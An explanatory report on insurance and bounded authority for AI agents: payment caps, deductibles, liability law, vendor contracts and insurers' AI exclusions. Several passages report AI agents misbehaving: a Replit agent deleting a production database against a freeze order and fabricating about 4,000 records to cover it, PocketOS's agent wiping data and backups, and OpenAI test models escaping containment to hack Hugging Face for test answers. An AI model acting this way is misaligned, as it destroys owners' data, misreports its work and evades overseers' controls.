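# Can Insurers Require AI Systems to Operate Within Bounded Authority?

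## What are bounded authority and insurability?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools or machines, with little or no human approval of each step. Firms use such agents to make payments, change databases and write software, and a wrong action can cost the firm money or harm someone else. Businesses usually insure against such risks. Insurers often cover only buyers who take certain precautions, and one obvious precaution for an AI agent is to limit what it may do.

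A wholesaler might let an AI agent pay its suppliers from a bank account that holds $2 million. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and sends the money. If it has unlimited access to the account, one misplaced decimal point or one forged invoice can empty it. The wholesaler could instead have its bank apply four rules. The agent may pay at most $5,000 at a time and $20,000 a day, only suppliers on an approved list can receive money, and any larger payment waits until an employee approves it. The agent would still make the same mistakes, but without an employee's approval it could send at most $20,000 a day in error. If a bookkeeper checks the account every five working days, at most $100,000 can go astray before someone notices, and all of it goes to firms that the wholesaler knows and can ask for the money back.

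Each rule prevents losses that the others would allow. Without the daily cap, the agent could pay a false invoice for $200,000 in forty instalments of $5,000. Without the list of suppliers, a forger could collect $20,000 every day. Even with all the rules in place, an employee can approve a forged invoice, and no cap helps when the agent fails to pay a bill that is due.

In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading bot named Lobstar Wilde made this kind of mistake when it sent a stranger about 1,000 times as many tokens as intended, worth roughly $250,000 at the time (Sikder, 2026, *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*). A cap on each transfer set anywhere near the intended amount would have stopped it.

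Bounded authority is the general name for rules like the wholesaler's. It means enforced limits on which actions an AI system may take, on what, up to what amount, and when a human must approve. The limits have five dimensions:

| Dimension | Unlimited access | Bounded authority |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Anything the account allows, including loans and transfers abroad | Paying invoices |
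| Object | Any recipient | Suppliers on the approved list |
| Amount | The whole balance | $5,000 per payment |
| Time | No restriction | $20,000 per day |
| Approval | None | An employee approves any payment above $5,000 |

The same dimensions apply to any consequential resource, meaning money, data, credentials, equipment or infrastructure whose misuse can cause serious loss. A software firm might restrict a coding agent to a test copy of the database, where it can read and edit records but not delete them. The firm might also cap the number of records the agent can change, set its login to expire after an hour, and have an engineer confirm any irreversible action.

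### Enforced limits and instructions

A firm can write "never pay more than $5,000" into an agent's instructions, or it can have the bank reject larger payments. Only the bank's rule counts as bounded authority, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions, as long as the bank's software is sound.

At least five large American banks block outside AI agents from customer accounts altogether, and the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Meta's Muse agent from moving money, according to Hinton (2026), in *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* A narrower limit is a restricted digital token, which lets an agent spend only within set bounds. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance's Key Role for AI Agents*, an opinion piece by a partner at a technology firm, describes work by Google and Mastercard toward such tokens.

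Instructions alone have failed to prevent serious damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database (the live database a business runs on) after being instructed to freeze all changes. The agent then generated about 4,000 fake records that covered up the loss.

In April 2026 PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, had a similar experience. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the deletion wiped out months of customer data and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent broke its safety rules, which nothing enforced, according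 to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports his complaint that the cloud provider let one command erase the data and the backups without confirmation, and that the agent had access credentials with very broad permissions. In terms of the table, the agent could take any kind of action on any object without approval.

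It is less clear how much data PocketOS permanently lost. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the newest surviving copy was three months old, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data. The Verge also advises caution about the details, since some of them come from the chatbot's own account.

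The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, was a different kind of failure because the agents got past limits that were being enforced. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test in an isolated environment without direct internet access, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. About 700 agents took part, according to reviews by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research cited in Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*.

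The known damage to data was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. Its later reconstruction found that the only customer content involved was five datasets with apparent links to hacking tests. Hugging Face still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It asked OpenAI for computing capacity worth $100 million. OpenAI had not agreed to provide it when *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported the demand in late July. The figure is a poor measure of the loss because it is an opening demand. The legal costs are still unknown. A nonprofit group has sued OpenAI, which calls that suit "completely without merit". California's attorney general followed in November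 with a suit seeking civil penalties and a court order, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports, and no court has yet tested his allegations.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so the breach is weak evidence about agents in ordinary business use. But it does mean an insurer who relies on a limit has to ask how hard that limit is to get around. A bank's payment cap has to withstand an agent that misreads invoices, while the containment around an agent built to find security flaws has to withstand much more.

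### How insurance works

Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a known cost. The wholesaler, as policyholder, pays the insurer a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer pays for covered losses when they happen. It seldom pays all of a loss. The policyholder first bears a fixed amount, the deductible, and the insurer then pays no more than the policy limit. For a covered loss S, a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer pays

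min(max(S − D, 0), C)

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression in its model of losses from AI agents. Suppose the wholesaler's policy has a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $1 million. If the agent misdirects $15,000, the insurer pays nothing. If it has unlimited access and loses $1.8 million, the insurer pays $1 million and the wholesaler bears $800,000. By limiting the agent, the four rules also limit the insurer's exposure, because the worst week of unapproved payments then costs $100,000, of which the insurer pays $75,000.

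The payout depends on what counts as one loss. The law firm Stewarts points out in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that thousands of agent actions might form a single event or several. If the agent makes forty wrong payments of $5,000 and each is a separate loss, every one falls below the deductible and the wholesaler recovers nothing. If they form one loss of $200,000, the wholesaler recovers $175,000.

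Exclusions and policy conditions narrow the cover further. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy, such as all losses involving AI. A policy condition is a duty the policyholder must meet, such as keeping the $5,000 cap switched on, and a breach can reduce or defeat a claim. Insurers also buy reinsurance, which is insurance against their own large losses. They need it most when a single cause, such as a fault in a widely used AI model, could harm many policyholders at once.

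First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own losses, and liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others. When PocketOS lost its database, the cost of restoring the data was a first-party loss. If a car rental business had sued PocketOS over lost bookings, that claim would have fallen under liability insurance. It is less clear whether an existing policy would have paid, partly because cyber policies tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder, and no intruder was involved.

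Insurance can also create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss. After buying cover, the wholesaler might raise the agent's cap from $5,000 to $50,000 to save staff time on approvals, knowing that the insurer will pay for most of the resulting mistakes. The deductible counters this by leaving the wholesaler with a share of every loss.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest buyers to seek cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose two firms use the same payment agent. One has strict caps and expects average losses of $2,000 a year, while the other has no caps and expects $18,000. An insurer that cannot see the difference charges both the average, $10,000, leaving aside its own costs. The careful firm finds this too expensive and declines, so the insurer collects $10,000 from the careless firm and expects to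 pay out $18,000. Trout and colleagues consider this danger high for AI agents, since firms know far more about their own safeguards than insurers do. A cap that the insurer can verify lets it tell the two firms apart, and making the cap a condition of the policy discourages the careful firm from becoming careless once insured.

Insurability is the degree to which insurers can cover a risk at a premium that buyers will pay and that keeps insurers solvent. According to Trout and colleagues, a risk is more insurable when there are many similar, independent cases, when losses are accidental and have a definite time, place, amount and cause, when the chance of loss can be calculated, and when premiums are affordable.

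Xu and colleagues argue that an unrestricted, general-purpose agent fails this test. An agent that pays invoices one month and redesigns a database the next leaves no comparable record from which to estimate its next loss. They conclude that an insurer can cover only an agent with a defined role and bounded permissions. They support this with a mathematical result and with tests on simulated customers and real records of coding agents at work. They had no histories of settled insurance claims, because none yet exist for AI agents. Their conclusion is probably too strong as a claim about what insurers will sell, since insurability also depends on how much risk an insurer is willing to take, and some already cover errors by AI models. It is more convincing as a claim about degree, because a narrower role makes one month's record more useful for predicting the next.

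### Why insurers might be able to set limits

The case for insurers as a source of limits on AI agents runs in three steps:

1. Firms that build or use AI agents need insurance, because they cannot or will not bear large losses themselves.
2. Insurers can refuse to sell it.
3. An insurer that can refuse can also sell on terms, and one of the terms can be bounded authority.

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* also raises the possibility that insurance, or a lack of affordable cover, could impose guardrails on AI. In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite, over 90% of business leaders saw a need for cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. These figures are better evidence of interest than of sales, because respondents did not have to buy a policy.

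Insurers refuse some AI risks. The specialist insurer Armilla avoids anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health, and it tests AI models for weaknesses before agreeing to cover them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Policies have also begun to mention authority. The National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell has announced for small and medium-sized American businesses. The policy, on sale from January 2027, covers losses when AI systems exceed their authority or act without required approval. Covering such losses does not in itself require a business to limit its agent's authority, but a business that never set a limit would find it hard to show that its agent had exceeded one.

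One obstacle to insurers requiring limits on AI systems is that many firms may already have cover with no terms about AI. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents sat in silent coverage, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI losses. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup with an interest in new AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. But even if the true share is much smaller, many firms would have no reason to accept limits in exchange for cover.

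Insurers also have little influence over the biggest AI developers, which can pay many claims from their own funds and would lose little if an insurer withdrew its cover. Specialist insurers put these developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, Hindustan Times reports, while the reinsurer Munich Re offers cover for model errors of up to $50 million. At the other end of the market, a firm with few assets, which lawyers call "judgment-proof", may go without insurance because it could never pay a large judgment anyway.

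An insurer's refusal to cover an agent does not stop a firm from running it, either. A firm that meets an exclusion can carry the risk itself and leave the agent's access unchanged, or look for a rival insurer that asks fewer questions. Trout and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom if reinsurers tolerate lax standards among the insurers they cover. An insurer that does set a limit also has to check whether the firm keeps to it. The wholesaler can change its agent's permissions in a few minutes, and an insurer that checks only at annual renewal could miss the change for up to a year.

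Some risks may remain hard to insure no matter how well each firm behaves. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to figures used by Trout and colleagues, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. Caps at each firm would reduce individual losses, but those losses would still be correlated.

The first step also depends on the law. A firm has good reason to insure its own money and data, but little reason to buy liability cover for harm to others unless a court could make it pay.

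## Who pays when an AI system causes a loss?

Suppose the wholesaler hires an accounting firm to keep its books, and the firm gives the work to an AI agent. The firm rents the agent from a software vendor, which built it on a model from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The agent then deletes the wholesaler's order records. Restoring them costs $100,000, and the wholesaler loses $500,000 in sales while it cannot fill orders.

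The accounting firm (the deployer), the vendor, the model developer or the wholesaler itself could have to bear the $600,000 loss. Whoever would have to pay has a reason to buy insurance. If a court would make the accounting firm pay, and the chance of such a loss is 2% a year, its average loss would be $12,000 a year. The firm might pay a $15,000 premium to avoid a sudden $600,000 bill, and it might agree to stop the agent from deleting records if that lowers the premium. If no court would make the firm pay, it has no reason to buy this insurance, so an insurer can't offer it a lower premium in exchange for restricting the agent.

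The history of workplace injuries gives this argument some support. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that insurers' inspectors and safety engineers began working to reduce factory accidents once the law clearly made employers liable in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Insurers probably deserve only part of the credit, since machinery also improved over those years.

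### Negligence

The wholesaler would normally claim first against the accounting firm, the only one of the three companies it has a contract with. It could argue that the firm broke its promise to look after the books, or that the firm was negligent. Keith (2026) explains in *Panel* that a negligence claim generally needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury and a causal link between the failure and the injury. An accountant owes its client a duty of care, so the argument would mostly be about precautions, such as whether the agent needed permission to delete records and whether the firm kept a separate backup.

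Stewarts argues that a claim over an agent that has "gone rogue" will probably fail unless the operator neglected reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the damage. If the accounting firm took every sensible precaution and the agent deleted the records anyway, the wholesaler could bear the whole $600,000 loss.

The law expects firms to guard against harm they can foresee, so the precautions that count as sensible change as incidents become public. Jarvis (2026), in *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere*, predicts that the Hugging Face breach will lead people to expect more precautions from any company using advanced agents. After the PocketOS incident, the accounting firm would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent deleting a database.

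Claims by strangers are harder. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* gives the example of a personal assistant agent that must book a class at midnight. The server holding its user's data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks the server and leaks other people's personal information. The company that built the model has never heard of the server's owner, and it is unclear whether the company owed the owner a duty of care.

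A hacking victim might turn to computer crime laws instead, but these generally require intent. According to The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, law firms say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without human direction. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill two American senators announced in October 2026, would expose both builders and users of agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking.

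Even a strong claim costs the responsible firm nothing if nobody brings it. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue OpenAI, The Indian Express reports, although others have sued the company.

### Does it matter that the agent exceeded its authority?

A deployer has a weak defense if it argues that its AI agent did something nobody allowed it to do. Employers sometimes win with this argument, because they usually do not have to pay for harm that an employee causes on a private errand, which the law calls a "frolic". But the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) concludes that a company therefore cannot blame a frolic by its AI agent.

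Air Canada tried a related argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Business Law Today reports that the tribunal held the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

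*Moffatt* is well known, but its authority is limited. It does not bind courts elsewhere, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that breached a limit. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*), so an airline that had tested its chatbot well would have had a better defence.

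The deployer's position also depends on what the agent did. Suppose the wholesaler tells its agent never to order more than 1,000 crates of coffee, and the agent orders 10,000. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can bind a firm to a contract that no human reviewed. The wholesaler probably has to honour the order, since the supplier could not have known about the instruction. It would have a better case for refusing it if it had told the supplier in advance that larger orders need an employee's signature.

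If the agent instead damages a stranger's property or data, the wholesaler's limits matter more because they are evidence of care. A firm has a reasonable defence to a negligence claim if it blocked the agent from deleting anything and can show that the agent got around the block through an unknown software flaw. Its defence is weaker if it only told the agent not to delete anything. Enforced limits can therefore help a liability insurer by preventing some losses and by making its policyholder less likely to owe money for the rest. Switching them off can also count against the policyholder.

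In August 2026, an American appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that the AI company Perplexity broke federal hacking law when its agents covertly entered private Amazon customer accounts. The Indian Express notes that those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling offers little guidance on an agent that acts against its user's wishes.

### How contracts move the loss

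If the accounting firm has to pay the wholesaler, it will want to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor will want to recover it from the model developer. Their contracts usually make this difficult. Many technology contracts include a disclaimer, which removes promises about quality, and a cap on damages. They may also include an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover claims that third parties bring against the other.

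Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide its models "as is" and leave the customer to judge where human review is appropriate. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement has a similar structure. Meta's terms for businesses, which took effect on 30 October 2026, make customers "solely responsible" for the risks of its AI features, according to the National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*.

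| Developer | Limits on what it owes a customer | Claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At most the last 12 months' fees, and nothing for lost data or profits | Those over the customer's data or prohibited uses |
| OpenAI | At most the last 12 months' payments, and nothing for lost profits, with exceptions such as gross negligence | Those over the customer's data, its applications or its breach of the agreement |
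| Meta | Nothing for lost profits or revenue, as far as the law permits | Those over the customer's use of Meta's business agents |

Anthropic and OpenAI promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims, and their liability caps do not apply to that promise. The promise would not help the accounting firm, because its client has lost data.

If the accounting firm pays its vendor $24,000 a year under terms like Anthropic's, it can recover at most $24,000 of the $600,000, and perhaps nothing, because the terms exclude lost data and lost profits. The firm bears at least $576,000 of the loss.

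The wholesaler never signed these contracts, so they do not stop it from suing the model developer directly. But an indemnity can shift the developer's costs back to its customers. Under OpenAI's agreement, a vendor that builds an agent on OpenAI's model must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the vendor's application, and the cap on damages does not limit this duty. The vendor may have obtained a similar promise from the accounting firm. National Law Review warns that a business whose Meta agent misstates a refund policy on WhatsApp may face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, depending on the wording, the claim and the local law.

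Contracts can also make the user responsible for setting limits. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users decide what access and authority to give its agents, must set "appropriate limits", and are responsible for the agents' actions and payments. This is partly reasonable, because the accounting firm knows better than OpenAI whether an agent needs to delete records. But the firm cannot fix a defect in the model, and a developer that pays for few of its customers' losses has less reason to fix it.

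Vendors may be liable for some claims. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued Workday, which sells AI hiring software, for discrimination. According to Dickinson Wright, a federal court in California allowed the claim to continue because a vendor could be liable as an employer's agent. "Agent" here has its ordinary legal meaning of a company acting for another, so the decision is consistent with the rule that software is only an instrument.

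### Product liability

Product liability can apply to a developer that has no contract with the victim. Under strict product liability, the victim must show that a defect in the product caused harm, but not that anyone was careless. American courts are still deciding whether AI systems count as products. Dickinson Wright reports that in 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. That ruling did not decide whether the company must pay.

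The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including cloud services, and makes providers of AI systems liable as manufacturers, as Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once a claim is plausible. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but the company can rebut the presumption.

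The directive also makes liability harder for insurers to limit. It removes the old financial caps, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates or continued learning under their control. People can generally bring claims up to ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

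Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* warns that a business that substantially modifies a product may take on the manufacturer's liability, and that reconfiguring software could be enough. A deployer that removes a vendor's built-in limits on an agent might therefore take on the vendor's liability.

The directive would not help the wholesaler, because only natural persons can claim under it, and they can claim for lost data only if they did not use the data professionally. If the agent had wiped a customer's family photographs, the customer might have a claim. For its lost order records, the wholesaler still has to rely on its contract and on negligence. The directive will mainly increase demand for insurance among companies whose AI products can injure consumers or damage their property.

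Many countries were also late to enact the directive. In early November 2026, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Twelve other states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Ireland said it would meet the deadline but had not published a draft law by early December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law, so victims in a late country may have to sue under the old rules for a while.

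The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules. The European Commission withdrew it in late 2025, which leaves negligence to each country's law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

### When a firm cannot pay

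A clear liability rule has little effect on a firm that cannot pay. Suppose a startup with $20 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. On average the agent causes $10 million of harm a year. The startup, however, can lose only what it has. For a yearly chance p, a loss L and assets A, its average cost is

p × min(L, A)

which comes to 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a year. If the loss happens, victims go without the other $980 million.

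This distorts the startup's decisions about safety. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent an average of $5 million of harm a year but save the startup only $100,000, so the startup has no financial reason to buy it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes this as a form of moral hazard, because a firm that can't cover the harm it causes can lose only what it has. The calculation leaves out future profits. Owners who expect to build a very valuable company have more than $20 million to lose and may be more careful.

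Insurance corrects the distortion only if the policy is large enough. Suppose the startup buys a policy with a $50 million limit. The safeguard now also saves the insurer $250,000 a year on average, but the startup and insurer's combined saving of $350,000 is still well below the safeguard's cost. A $1 billion loss would still use up the $50 million and bankrupt the startup. To keep any of its $20 million in assets, the startup would need more than $980 million of cover, which would cost nearly $10 million a year before the insurer's expenses. Few owners would buy that much voluntarily, which is a standard argument for compulsory insurance.

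Limits on the agent can reduce the problem directly. If they hold the largest possible loss to $15 million, the startup can pay all of it and has a reason to prevent it. It would also need only a $15 million policy, which is much easier to find than one for $1 billion.

### Other sources of demand

Even where liability is weak, a firm may need insurance to win a customer. Large companies hesitate to buy from young AI vendors whose products they cannot easily assess, and proof of insurance can reassure them. Trout attributes the boom in AI insurance startups to this lack of trust, but he works for one of them, and their growing number is only indirect evidence of what customers require. Indemnities also increase demand for insurance, because a business that has promised to cover a developer's legal costs has a new liability to insure.

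Lenders can be more forceful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required the cover, and the American government had to step in, as Trout recounts. Banks could similarly require AI cover from borrowers whose warehouses or payment systems depend on AI agents. The terrorism case shows how strong such a requirement can be, but it is not evidence that banks already impose one for AI.

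Investors have a related interest, since a large judgment can wipe out the value of their shares. Company directors may also want cover for themselves. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Stewarts expects directors could also face claims over poor management of AI risks or misleading statements to shareholders. Directors and officers insurance may pay for these claims, so a board that wants this cover might have to answer an insurer's questions about the company's agents.

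Public bodies commonly require their contractors to carry liability insurance, and they could extend the requirement to AI losses. But a city that asks a software vendor for "$5 million of general liability insurance" might receive a valid certificate for a policy that excludes AI. The city would have to name AI losses in the contract to create demand for AI cover. It would also have to specify the AI agent's limits if it wanted to influence what the agent may do.

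## What do insurers cover and exclude now?

The wholesaler and its accounting firm probably hold several insurance policies, and perhaps none of them mentions AI. Any coverage those policies provide for AI losses is called silent coverage. During 2026, many American insurers prepared to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, while a few specialists sold affirmative coverage, which names AI losses expressly. At the end of the year, a firm could hold some policies that don't mention AI, some that exclude AI losses and some that expressly cover them.

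### Silent coverage

Silent coverage still accounts for most insured AI risk. Until recently, it came mainly from cyber and technology errors and omissions policies, according to the law firm Fenwick. Errors and omissions insurance, also called professional liability insurance, pays when a client claims that a firm's work was faulty.

Many older policies cover a broad class of loss, and if nothing in the policy excludes AI, an insurer can't refuse a claim merely because software made the mistake. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* argues that this broad coverage may make new AI risks less of a problem under traditional policies. It also warns that older exclusions for cyber incidents, data or professional services can defeat a claim even if they don't mention AI.

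National Law Review predicts two kinds of dispute over how old policy wording applies to AI systems. General liability insurance covers accidental injury and damage, so an insurer might argue that harm from an AI system was not accidental because the firm chose to deploy it. Under a professional liability policy, an insurer might argue that copying an AI system's answer is not a professional service.

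Insurers also dislike policies that don't mention AI, because they may be covering a risk they never priced. If the wholesaler puts an AI system in control of its forklifts halfway through the year, it may pay the same premium until renewal.

### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy language that insurers use across the United States. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add three ISO exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which normally cover bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

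| Form | Policy it changes | Losses it removes if they arise out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations (harm from goods sold or work finished) | Bodily injury and property damage |

All three forms define generative AI as a machine learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code (wording reproduced in PropertyCasualty360, 2025). An agent built on a large language model almost certainly fits this definition.

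The phrase "arising out of" makes the exclusions broad, because AI need not be the only cause of the harm. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later accident, the insurer could refuse the whole claim.

All of the forms apply the same terms to an agent with strict limits and an agent with none. A firm that caps every payment and has an employee approve every irreversible action loses the same cover as a firm that does neither. An exclusion gives the firm a reason to be careful, because the firm bears the whole loss, but the insurer gives up its chance to ask for particular precautions.

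The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for directors and officers, errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability policies. It removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The listed examples include promises made by a chatbot, so an airline with this clause in its professional liability policy probably could not claim for a case like *Moffatt*. They also include inadequate policies or training on AI, so a firm could not avoid the exclusion by arguing that its real mistake was poor supervision of the agent.

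Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than ISO's. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and Reuters (2025) notes that even a statistical model might qualify. A court could read the clause more narrowly.

By October 2026 Verisk had not added an exclusion for agentic AI, but a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that the company was considering one. In general liability policies that already contain CG 40 47, such an exclusion might change little for agents built on language models, but it would matter more for agents that use other kinds of AI.

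### How many policies contain these exclusions?

Nobody has published a reliable count of policies. The best figures are for filings with state regulators, which insurers make before using a new form. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia by the end of July 2026. Of these, 2,369 were in force, up from none in mid-2025.

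A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show that it has done so. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) lists Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG among the insurers that had filed the ISO forms or their own versions by April, but these filings do not prove the claim in its title. AIG's filing is also weak evidence of its plans, because a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

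The broker Gallagher writes in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on policies. Insurance lawyer Alana McMullin, interviewed in July for Jergler's (2026) *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, thought wider use would probably follow the filings but did not expect a clear picture until policies came up for renewal. Bloomberg Law still describes the rollout as limited.

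Insurers are also adding AI exclusions to crime, employment and professional liability policies, according to Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, which found cyber policies largely unaffected. National Law Review, however, reports that insurers are already amending many cyber policies to exclude risks such as algorithmic bias.

### Marsh's objection

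In October 2026 Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers to oppose AI exclusions. Nick Studer, the head of its brokerage business, called them a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. Marsh threatened to recommend that clients buy elsewhere if an insurer imposed the exclusions. It also accepted that agentic AI might create new exposures, which brokers, insurers and clients would have to manage together.

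Studer's main argument is that AI is becoming too entangled with ordinary business to separate out. Suppose one of the wholesaler's employees asks a chatbot how high to stack some pallets, and the stack falls on a visitor. This is an ordinary warehouse accident, but under CG 40 47 the wholesaler and its insurer would have to argue about how much the chatbot contributed. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, added that there had been "very limited claim activity to date".

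Marsh represents insurance buyers, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad, but some insurers partly agree with it. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for corporate buyers, calls AI a "multiplier" of existing risks and predicts that most AI incidents will look like familiar claims for fraud, privacy breaches or bad advice.

Insurers have reasonable arguments for excluding AI risks. With few claims, they have little data for setting a price, and a fault in one popular model could lead many policyholders to claim at once. National Law Review describes exclusions as a middle course between accepting an unpriced risk and turning away every business that uses AI. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, Verisk wrote its forms after insurers asked for them.

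A broker that can move clients away from an insurer over an exclusion, as Marsh threatened to do, can do the same if the insurer demands limits on AI agents, such as strict payment caps. An insurer would find it easier to insist on caps if its rivals did too.

### Policies written for AI

Munich Re, Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) are four of the best-known sellers of affirmative coverage. Their policies cover different events.

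Munich Re has sold its aiSure product since 2018. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as insurance for a performance guarantee. For example, a vendor might promise that its software will catch 95% of forged invoices, and owe its customers money if it catches fewer. The insurance covers what the vendor owes. Munich Re's public materials emphasise model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as real data come to differ from the training data. This cover is useful when a model gets worse, but that risk is quite different from an agent emptying a bank account.

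Armilla's policy comes closer to covering that problem. It covers claims over "AI agent failures", meaning incorrect decisions, improper use of tools and escalation errors, according to Armilla AI (2026). Paying a $50,000 invoice without waiting for an employee's approval would presumably count as an escalation error. The policy also covers inaccurate or harmful outputs, data leaks and damage to other people's property.

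AIUC insures companies that sell AI agents, so that those companies can protect their business customers. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification. Testudo mainly serves firms that use generative AI from outside vendors. Its policy, which it began selling in January 2026, covers claims for financial loss, injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and accidental disclosure of data.

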